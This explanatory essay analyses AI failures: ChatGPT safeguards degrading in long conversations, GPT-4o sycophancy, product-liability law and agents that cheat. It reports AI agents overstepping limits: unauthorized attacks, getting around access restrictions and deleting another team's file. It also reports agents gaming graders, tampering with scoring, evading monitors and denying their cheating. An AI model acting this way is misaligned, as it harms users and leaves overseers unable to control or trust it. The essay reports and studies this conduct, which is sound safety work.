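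The pandemic explanation for the errors of Epic's model specifies a difference, and the alert counts confirm that something changed in the spring of 2020. But it fails the next requirement. Although COVID-19 is a good explanation for the sudden increase in alerts to nurses, it is a poor explanation for why the alerts were so often wrong, because the model had already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at the same hospital in 2018 and 2019.

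Hospitals can protect themselves by running a model silently on their own patients before anyone acts on its scores, as Finlayson and colleagues recommend and as Mass General Brigham and Tufts did. A silent trial shows how well the model works but not why it falls short of the vendor's figures. Working out how much each cause contributes to the shortfall requires the model's errors on both the vendor's development data and the hospital's patients. Epic had the first set of errors and Michigan had the second, so a vendor that blames a hospital's unusual patients has to be willing to share the model's errors on its development data.

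## ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations and who is liable

On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Adam, who lived in California, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement released the same day, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." For example, ChatGPT might correctly give someone a suicide hotline number at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The statement refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" but does not name Raine.

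### How to test whether length is the cause

OpenAI's explanation is that the safeguards worked in common, short exchanges and weakened in long ones. This is a distribution shift explanation, although OpenAI does not use the term. A chatbot's input is the whole conversation so far, so the model's input at the 500th message is very different from a single question. The reference environment is presumably the set of conversations that OpenAI used for safety training. The company does not say how long those were, so the claim that they included too few long ones is an inference.

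A developer could test the explanation by measuring how often the model's replies break its safety rules at each point in a conversation. Counting the conversations that go wrong is not enough. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 breaks the rules, however long the conversation has lasted. The chance that a conversation with n replies contains at least one bad reply is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ,

which is about 1 percent for 10 replies and 48 percent for 650. Long conversations would be far more dangerous even though the safeguards had not degraded at all. The shift explanation requires the failure rate per reply to rise.

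People who write to a chatbot about suicide for hours may also be in greater distress than people who ask one question, and their requests may be harder to handle. A fair test of the effect of length would place the same request after 1, 50 and 500 messages, with some of the earlier messages on harmless subjects. As with the sepsis model, length would not explain any failure rate the chatbot already had in short conversations.

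Even if failures did become more common as conversations got longer, gaps in the training data might not be the cause. The model might lose track of what the user wrote earlier, or training might have taught it to go along with someone who confides in it. Adding long conversations to the safety training would be an obvious way to fill gaps in the data, but it might do little to reduce a tendency to agree with users.

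The Raines' *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025, cites figures from OpenAI's report on its tests of a later model, GPT-5. GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine used, handled 100 percent of the test prompts about self-harm instructions correctly when each was a single question, but 73.5 percent in conversations of several turns. This drop fits the distribution shift explanation, but the two sets of tests may also have differed in difficulty, and a test of several turns is much shorter than months of daily use.

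OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published two months after the company's first statement, describes a more suitable test. OpenAI used difficult long conversations in which the user asked for self-harm instructions, and found that the safeguards of an updated GPT-5 held up better over the course of these conversations. It estimated that its latest models remained more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI can therefore measure how safety changes with conversation length. To explain what happened to Raine, it would need the same measurements for the versions of GPT-4o he used up to April 2025.

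### What the Raines allege

The Raines agree that the safeguards weaken in long conversations. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to produce such conversations and then tested its safety almost entirely on single questions. They say a memory feature, on by default, stored personal details and used them to keep their son engaged. The model also, they say, wrote as if it had feelings, flattered users, and tended to give replies that invited another message. According to the Raines, by March 2025 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day with ChatGPT, and the exchanges eventually exceeded 650 messages a day.

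The Raines also allege that OpenAI loosened its rules. Until May 2024, its guidelines required the model to refuse requests for self-harm content. OpenAI then issued the Model Spec, a longer document on how its models should behave. According to the Raines, it required the model to take extra care with such requests, but also to assume that users had good intentions and not to ask them what they meant. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) describes an allegation that the company weakened the rules again two months before the death. The Raines add that OpenAI had the means to make ChatGPT refuse requests, since it flatly refused to reproduce copyrighted text. Citing press reports, they also say that the company cut months of planned safety testing to one week to release GPT-4o a day before a Google event.

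If these allegations are true, they describe several different failures. A model that kept talking to suicidal users because its rules required it to would have had a misspecified objective, and would have done the same in short conversations. If design choices made conversations longer, OpenAI helped create the conditions in which its safeguards weakened, much as food companies help shape what people eat. The Raines also say that OpenAI's moderation software rated the last image their son uploaded at 0 percent for self-harm risk. Conversation length is a poor explanation for misjudging a single image, and OpenAI listed such misjudgments separately from the problem with long conversations in its August statement.

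The allegation about engagement is the hardest to assess from outside. The Raines infer OpenAI's motive partly from how the model behaved, but a chatbot may keep asking questions because its developer rewarded long sessions or because the people who rated its answers liked attentive ones. OpenAI denies rewarding long sessions and wrote in August, "Our goal isn't to hold people's attention." The company's records of what training rewarded and which measurements decided whether a new version was released would be much better evidence than either side's description.

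Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *TIME* that, according to the family's lawyers, the amended complaint also changes the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. Intentional misconduct will be harder to prove. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that the safeguards could degrade, but it wrote only that it had learned this "over time." The Raines leave open whether the company found out before it released GPT-4o or in the months afterward.

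### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI filed its response in November 2025. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts in the several years before he began using it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the original complaint had quoted the chats selectively and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

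*OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) quotes another part of the filing, in which OpenAI attributed the harm to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. OpenAI pointed to its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its protections. It also invoked Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for content that others provide. Lawyers dispute whether it covers text that a company's own model generates.

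The 100 referrals are relevant evidence, but the safeguards could still have degraded. OpenAI's own example was a model that mentions a hotline early on and fails later. It matters whether the referrals became rarer as the months passed and what else the model wrote in the same conversations. The full, dated transcripts should show both.

The misuse argument fits a pattern described in *We're Not Done Yet*, an analysis by MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization. The analysis argues that people tend to hold users responsible for AI failures that were not entirely their fault. Its examples include Boeing, which initially blamed foreign pilots for the crashes of its 737 MAX, although the pilots' manual did not mention the software involved. MITRE reasonably lists unanticipated use among the reasons AI is hard to test, but OpenAI had anticipated suicidal users. By its own account, the company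 had been training its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions.

### No finding yet

In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) put the Raine case and 11 others against OpenAI under one judge, despite the Raines' opposition, and paused the cases until that judge was assigned. The original petition for coordination covered eight cases, in which only two of the people harmed were minors, so OpenAI's argument about parental consent would not apply to most of those people.

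In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side in the ChatGPT product liability cases (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Other plaintiffs filed four more suits on October 14, which their lawyers expect to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The same day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were not.

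All of these court decisions concern procedure. As of October 2026, no court had found that GPT-4o was defective, that OpenAI was negligent or that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI has explained another failure of GPT-4o differently. On April 25, 2025, it released an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, OpenAI attributed the problem partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

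ChatGPT's flattery resulted from a misspecified objective. Its designers wanted helpful answers, but training partly rewarded pleasing ones. The users had not changed, and the flattery could arise in familiar situations.

OpenAI also described how it missed the problem. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release was specifically for sycophancy, so it released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

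In an earlier statement about this episode, which the Raines quote, OpenAI conceded that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But Adam Raine died on April 11, two weeks before the update, so it cannot have affected him. The episode shows that OpenAI's training could produce flattery that its tests failed to catch, which makes the allegation about earlier versions of GPT-4o more plausible, but it does not establish that those versions had the same fault or that the same reward had shaped them.

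OpenAI also explained the flattery far more fully than the problem with long conversations. Within a week of releasing the update, it had identified a particular reward, explained how that reward encouraged the flattery, and withdrawn the update. Its statement about long conversations, that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", describes the failure but doesn't identify what in the training caused it.

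### Safety summaries, thirteen months later

OpenAI announced its most specific remedy in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 14, 2026). It had trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation when interpreting a later request. It had also introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can consult in a new conversation. A separate model writes these notes, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern.

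In tests that imitated long, high-risk conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in cases of possible harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the gains on ChatGPT's default model at the time were 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and 52 percent for possible harm to others.

OpenAI did not publish the rates it started from, but the gains put a limit on them. A success rate cannot exceed 100 percent. If safe responses in the long suicide and self-harm conversations rose by half, the earlier rate was at most

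100 / 1.5 ≈ 67 percent.

If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 50 percent. Either way, the model failed to give the intended response in at least a third of these cases before the update. The company had chosen difficult cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use was surely much lower. But seven months earlier, OpenAI had reported more than 95 percent reliability on a different set of difficult long conversations. Reliability figures for long conversations evidently depend a great deal on which conversations the developer tests.

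Before Raine's death, ChatGPT could already remember facts about a user from one conversation to the next, which was part of what the update required. The safety summaries also seem to have done little harm to the quality of ordinary chats, since people who compared chats with and without them had no meaningful preference. But the summaries depend on a model trained for safety reasoning, and OpenAI may not have had a good enough one in early 2025. The update's success in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI could have built it a year earlier.

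Testing GPT-4o in long conversations and recording when it broke its rules required no new invention. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced new evaluation methods that simulate extended conversations about mental health, but did not say what had prevented the company from using such methods earlier.

### Cause, foreseeability and liability

A causal explanation identifies what made the product fail. Liability, the legal duty to compensate someone for harm, also depends on what the company should have done. OpenAI could be right that long conversations weakened the safeguards and still be liable for selling a product that failed in them. It also might not be liable for a serious training mistake that made no difference to what happened to Raine.

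In California, plaintiffs usually have to show that the defect or negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm, but not necessarily the only one. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts would therefore not defeat the case by themselves, but they make it harder to prove what ChatGPT contributed. Courts have also traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone liable for another person's suicide, because they often treat it as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation.

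Foreseeability is where unfamiliar conditions could help a developer. Under the law of negligence, a company has to take reasonable care against harms that a reasonable company in its position would have anticipated. One traditional American formula, from the judge Learned Hand, holds that a company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of the harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

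B < P × L.

A company cannot estimate how often its safeguards fail in long conversations without testing them there. If it could have run those tests cheaply, not knowing the failure rate is a poor defense.

Whether the harm was foreseeable also depends on how broadly one describes it. OpenAI could easily have predicted that some suicidal teenagers would confide in a chatbot for weeks, though no one there could have predicted that this particular boy would die in April 2025. The legal test for foreseeability generally concerns the broader kind of harm rather than the exact events.

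In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users that August, according to the petition to coordinate the lawsuits, so this comes to over a million people a week. OpenAI published the estimate after Raine's death, but before he died it had already trained ChatGPT not to give self-harm instructions and forbidden such use in its terms, so it had considered that people might use ChatGPT this way.

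The argument may be stronger in other cases, such as the Florida suit against OpenAI over a mass shooting at a university. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned. If a user conceals a plan and asks only ordinary questions, the developer may have no reasonable way to detect it. The Raines, by contrast, say their son wrote about suicide openly and often.

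In 2026, OpenAI also wrote that the conditions in which it tests models "will never perfectly match those they encounter in actual use." This is true and a good reason to monitor models after release. It also means that a developer cannot claim to be surprised by distribution shift in general. To rely on unforeseeability, it would have to argue that nobody could reasonably have expected this particular shift, and hours-long conversations are a normal result of offering a chatbot at all hours.

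### Defective design in California

The Raines and the other plaintiffs rely mainly on product liability, the law covering harm caused by unsafe products. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the suits as applying traditional theories to a new technology. Besides negligence, the claims include strict liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

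California courts use two tests for a defective design, both from the 1978 case *Barker v. Lull Engineering*. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. It is also defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Juries can consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what it would have cost.

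The May 2026 update could matter because it bears on feasibility and cost. California does not let plaintiffs use later improvements to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make their products safer. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that this rule does not apply to strict liability. The Raines might therefore be able to cite the update in support of their strict liability claim, but not their negligence claim. They would still have to answer the objection that the technology was not ready in time.

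The Raines also allege failure to warn, which depends on whether OpenAI knew of the risk or could have known of it, given the best scientific knowledge available at the time. OpenAI's warning that safeguards may degrade in long conversations came more than four months after Adam Raine's death, so the family would need evidence that the company had found the problem, or that competent testers could have, while he was still using ChatGPT.

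A chatbot may not count as a product, because product liability law has traditionally covered physical objects and not ideas or information. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered this issue in a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over another teenager's death. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. She let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to accept a free speech defense. This early ruling decided only whether the suit could continue, and California judges do not have to follow it.

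The distinction she drew will be hard to apply to ChatGPT. A memory feature that is on by default is clearly part of the design. A sentence the model wrote to one user looks more like content, but the tendency to write such sentences came from training, which is also a design choice.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has settled some of these questions by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A 1985 directive still governs older products, but software substantially changed by an update can count as newly placed on the market. The new rules do not apply to the Raine case, which is a California case.

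The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or on the company's servers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Information itself is still not a product, so European courts may also have to distinguish a chatbot's design from its content. Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognized harm to psychological health.

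Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the group it is meant for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The directive's preamble counts some misuse as foreseeable, including the predictable behavior of children. A company cannot exclude its liability by contract, so terms of use like those OpenAI cites would not by themselves protect it. A court may still reduce the damages if the injured person was partly at fault.

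Injured people still have to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. For a claim about long conversations, the most useful evidence would probably be the developer's data on how often its safeguards fail at different conversation lengths.

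The defense for undiscoverable defects is the directive's closest equivalent to an excuse based on unfamiliar conditions. A company is not liable if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company itself knew. Countries can restrict or exclude this defense.

The period relevant to liability lasts as long as the company controls the product. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can update it every week. If researchers discover after the release that safeguards fail in long conversations, the company can no longer defend itself by arguing that nobody knew about the problem at release. It also cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect appeared only later, if its own update or its failure to provide a necessary one caused the defect.

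"Our training data did not include conversations like this" would therefore be a weak defense in Europe, because under the directive, the defense depends on whether anyone could have discovered the failure. It might cover a failure that emerges only after years of use by millions of people, in circumstances no tester could have reproduced, but it almost certainly would not cover one that testers can find by continuing a conversation for a few hundred messages.

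## AI agents that cheat on tasks

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing and running programs. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader often scores each attempt. A coding agent might earn reward when its code passes a set of tests. If it can also earn that reward by tampering with the tests, it may learn to do so, a behavior called reward hacking.

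A developer whose agent cheats on a customer's task could say that the task was unlike those in training. Training may instead have rewarded cheating, much as it rewarded flattery in GPT-4o. The developer could test this by rewarding cheating in training and checking whether the model then cheats more in the same situations.

### Training in which cheating pays

Anthropic published experiments of this kind in November 2025. Researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* adds that Anthropic had used these environments to develop its Claude models. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage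 safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do any of this.

Chat-style safety training then left models well behaved in chat but not in agent tasks. This looks like distribution shift, because the good behavior did not carry over to a kind of situation the training hadn't covered. A developer could truthfully say that the safety training had not included agent tasks.

But the model had learned to cheat on agent tasks, so they were new relative to its safety training and very familiar relative to its training as a whole. Whether they count as a distribution shift depends on the choice of reference environment, as it does with ancestral diets. The cheating began because coding environments rewarded it, and it persisted because the safety training didn't cover agent tasks. Adding those tasks to the safety training might suppress the cheating, while fixing the loopholes in the coding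 environments would remove the reason to learn it.

In a larger experiment from August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus in 80 production environments with known loopholes (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*). They think an ordinary training run might plausibly look like this if the company had made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking. In simulations, the model attacked computer systems outside its task, tampered with its own scoring and tried to evade monitoring. The same model never made an unauthorized attack before this training.

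The trained model misbehaved only when it could gain a score by doing so. In evaluations without a clear grader or a high-scoring way to misbehave, it appeared aligned, meaning it behaved as its developers intended. The earlier version did not attack anything in the conditions where the trained model did, so those conditions alone do not explain the misbehavior. But someone who saw those evaluations and then a real incident might well blame the incident's unusual conditions.

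The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of reward hacking, because more reinforcement learning may also make a model more capable and persistent. A fairer comparison would use a model trained for just as long in environments without loopholes. Qi and colleagues call their conclusion tentative and describe reward hacking as a plausible risk factor in recent cybersecurity incidents. They found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the task at hand.

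The instructions a model receives during training also seem to affect its behavior. Strict prompts against hacking made models more likely to sabotage and lie, according to The Decoder. A model that earns reward by breaking an explicit rule may learn that breaking rules is rewarded in general, not only on that test. Qi and colleagues recommend "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the scoring is acceptable, as one way to limit the damage from loopholes they miss.

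### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied the same tendency without deliberately creating it. They compare it to the CoinRun agent that learned to run right, but a language model's proxy goal could be to satisfy the grader. In one of their examples, a model received a request for a random odd number, along with stray text indicating that a grader would reward even ones, and answered 4.

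Simply telling a model what the grader wants is an unreliable test, because the model may not believe it. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, instead trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure is

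grader gap = rate₁ − rate₂,

where rate₁ is how often the first copy uses compact loops and rate₂ is how often the second does. If the rates are 80 and 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed OpenAI's leadership would have a negative gap. Both copies read about compact loops, so mere familiarity with them should not produce a gap.

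Højmark and colleagues applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. When the documents instead set users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation against one another, the gaps stayed small. They also tested models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to reward hack. One had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In a second, the gap changed much less.

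Unfamiliar test conditions don't explain the trend well, because the tests stayed the same while the amount of training changed. However, the results concern an older model, and a preference about loops is harmless in itself. Højmark and colleagues also distinguish following the grader from reward hacking, since a model may cheat out of a narrow habit without considering what the grader will reward.

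The honesty tests are closer to what customers care about. In one, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then could not finish its task without it. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version of o3 than in the early version. Such a model might be honest in every graded test but dishonest where it expects no grading. That would be a real failure under changed conditions, but training would have made the model prone to it.

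### Whether the models know the rules

An agent could also cheat because it failed to recognize that a shortcut was off limits. That failure would be a gap in its abilities, and clearer instructions might help.

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported evidence against this explanation. When asked after cheating on one of METR's tasks, o3 would acknowledge that the user had not wanted it done that way.

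Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether AI models cheat on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. A model counted as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules prohibited, and the institute did not prompt any model to cheat. An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions but could miss cases, so the measured cheating rates are lower bounds. All five frontier models cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

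A model's later denial of cheating is hard to interpret because the model may be hiding the cheating or may not recognize it as cheating. The reasoning that models write as they work is more informative. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions before taking them. In another example, Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but treated its own exceptions as acceptable. Clearer rules would have done little in these cases. The examples do not show why the models gave the rules so little weight, but one possible explanation is that they were rewarded for finishing the task by any means.

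### Twenty models in the same 25 scenarios

If unfamiliar conditions were enough to make agents cheat, different models should cheat about equally often in the same conditions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, tests 20 models in the same 25 scenarios and reports how often each one cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives more of the results:

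| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition is broader than reward hacking. Besides tampering with the scorer, it includes crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using.

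Small differences between models mean little because the estimates are imprecise. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table. Cheating every time in 15 of the 25 scenarios would give an average of only 60 percent, so Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated at least sometimes in 16 or more. A model could reach GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent by cheating in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the others.

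The scenarios alone therefore cannot explain why some models cheated more than others, just as cheap food alone cannot explain who becomes obese, since many people with access to it stay thin. Some difference between the models must also matter, but it need not be the reward. Their training data also differed, so a scenario that was unfamiliar to one model may have resembled another's training tasks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers probably did not train on the exact scenarios, but they may have trained on similar ones. A model might also cheat less because it overlooks the shortcut or recognizes that it is being tested.

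Cheating rates also vary between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 percent of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customers can reasonably ask a developer what it did differently. Outsiders can't work out whether the reward or the data made the difference, because they can't train models that differ in only one of them.

A good result on one test is also weak evidence of how a model will behave on other kinds of test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which preceded the model Gray Swan ranked first, carried out unauthorized attacks more often than two of its own predecessors. AISI had switched off safeguards that would normally block such activity. OpenAI may have improved the later model, or the two evaluations may measure different tendencies.

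### When a teammate cheats

Conditions can have large effects of their own. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, and Vaid varied the record's contents.

When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

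The effect lasted beyond the original task. Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. Exposure therefore accounts for 38 of the 70 percentage points. It does not explain the other 32, just as a distribution shift does not explain the errors a hospital model made before the shift.

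Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labeled it as rejected, and nearly all copied one labeled as accepted. An agent that cared only about its score should avoid a method that had just failed, so imitation probably plays a part as well. Vaid's experiments show that a company can make its agents cheat more by how it lets them share work, even without changing the models. They do not establish whether shared records were unfamiliar to the models.

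### Scattered errors

Some failures may be accidents rather than the result of a wrong goal or a change in conditions. The "hot mess" paper by Hägele and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, is the best-known case for treating many AI failures this way. It divides error into consistent mistakes (bias) and inconsistent ones (variance).

For software tasks, the researchers score each attempt 1 for every test the code passes and 0 for every test it fails. If an agent fails a particular test with probability q, then

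error = q = q² + q(1 − q).

The first part, q², is the squared bias, and q(1 − q) is the variance. The paper defines error-incoherence as the variance's share of the error, which is 1 − q. An agent that fails a test in 90 percent of attempts has an error-incoherence of 10 percent, because it nearly always gets the same bad result. One that fails in 10 percent of attempts has an error-incoherence of 90 percent.

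Hägele and colleagues usually had models attempt each task at least 30 times. Besides software repair, the tasks included science and general knowledge questions and a set of questions about AI safety. Errors tend to be less consistent when models reason or act for longer, and task difficulty explains only some of this. When the researchers divided attempts at the same task into longer and shorter ones, the two groups did about equally well, but variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer attempts.

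Within one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and, less clearly, more scattered errors on the hardest. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, as if they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

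An agent's inconsistency on the same task is good evidence that some failures are closer to slips than to plans. It also counts against blaming distribution shift for them, since an agent that succeeds on Monday and fails at the identical task on Tuesday has not met new conditions. Averaging E answers to the same question divides the variance by E, but it cannot undo an action the agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

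The paper is much less informative about cheating, because its measure would count an agent that passes a test by tampering with it as a success. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no meaningful flaws that would reward such cheating. They divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the designers intended. They worry that when the objective is poor, the second part would come to account for most of the bias as models improve.

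Scattered failures can also be purposeful. If researchers scored an agent on whether it cheated, and it cheated in one run out of 20, variance would make up 95 percent of its error by the formula above, largely because it cheated so rarely. The agent might still have worked skillfully toward a higher score each time it cheated.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the paper's measurements but argues that they do not settle how to govern AI. The paper measures consistency against known correct answers, which many real uses lack. Kinne is most concerned about "epistemic drift", in which a model's outputs gradually move away from the truth in one direction while still passing the usual checks. An organization that tests a model once and then watches only for erratic behavior would miss this drift.

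Kinne, who founded a company developing a way to detect such drift, reads the paper as implying that organizations should focus on preventing accidents instead of constraining wrong goals. That reading is not quite fair, because Hägele and colleagues conclude that research on reward hacking and misspecified goals becomes relatively more important. Steady drift would also count as bias in their framework if somebody kept the correct answers up to date. Kinne's main example, a study in which 43 percent of recalls of AI medical devices came within a year of authorization, may reflect inadequate testing before release more than drift afterward.

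The objection about governance is still sound. Suppose an agent cheats at random in 0.8 percent of runs and a company uses it 100,000 times. The company can expect cheating in about 800 runs, though nobody can predict which ones, just as the water flea grows unnecessary armor at a predictable rate. Whether 800 is acceptable depends on how much harm each one does, which the share of variance does not measure.

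### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that an internal model designed to work alone for long periods got around restrictions on what it could access and publish. OpenAI paused access to the model, added safeguards and then restored limited access.

OpenAI's main explanation is that its evaluations missed these behaviors. It had designed many of its controls to judge single actions, but this model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable and together led to something nobody would have approved. That explains why OpenAI did not find the problem before people in the company began using the model, but not why the model behaved this way.

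OpenAI also says the model behaved this way partly because it kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models tended to stop. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long tasks, and that training this ability kept a model aligned for longer. This improvement is good evidence that forgetting contributed to the problem, and forgetting over unusually long tasks could well be a capability failure under distribution shift.

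But forgetting cannot explain every case. In one, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get around a safeguard, so it had not forgotten the safeguard. Persistence explains more, but OpenAI does not say what in training made the model so persistent. If training rewarded finished tasks and did not penalize the model for ignoring limits, the training objective was at fault. To find out, OpenAI would need to compare versions of the model from different stages of training, as Højmark and colleagues did.

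The new safeguards included a monitor that follows a whole series of actions and can pause the model. When OpenAI reran some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. This shows that the monitoring works better, but it is weaker evidence that the model has become less inclined to misbehave.

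### Anthropic's revised explanation

Anthropic had a similar problem and changed its explanation of the cause. Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during four cybersecurity evaluations. An outside company had built the evaluations and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models they had no internet access. In July 2026, Anthropic described the first three incidents it found as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe everything they could reach was part of a simulation.

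This explanation blamed changed conditions, and it has remained popular. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says, "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." But by then Anthropic had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. In its September assessment, it instead blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuing a task.

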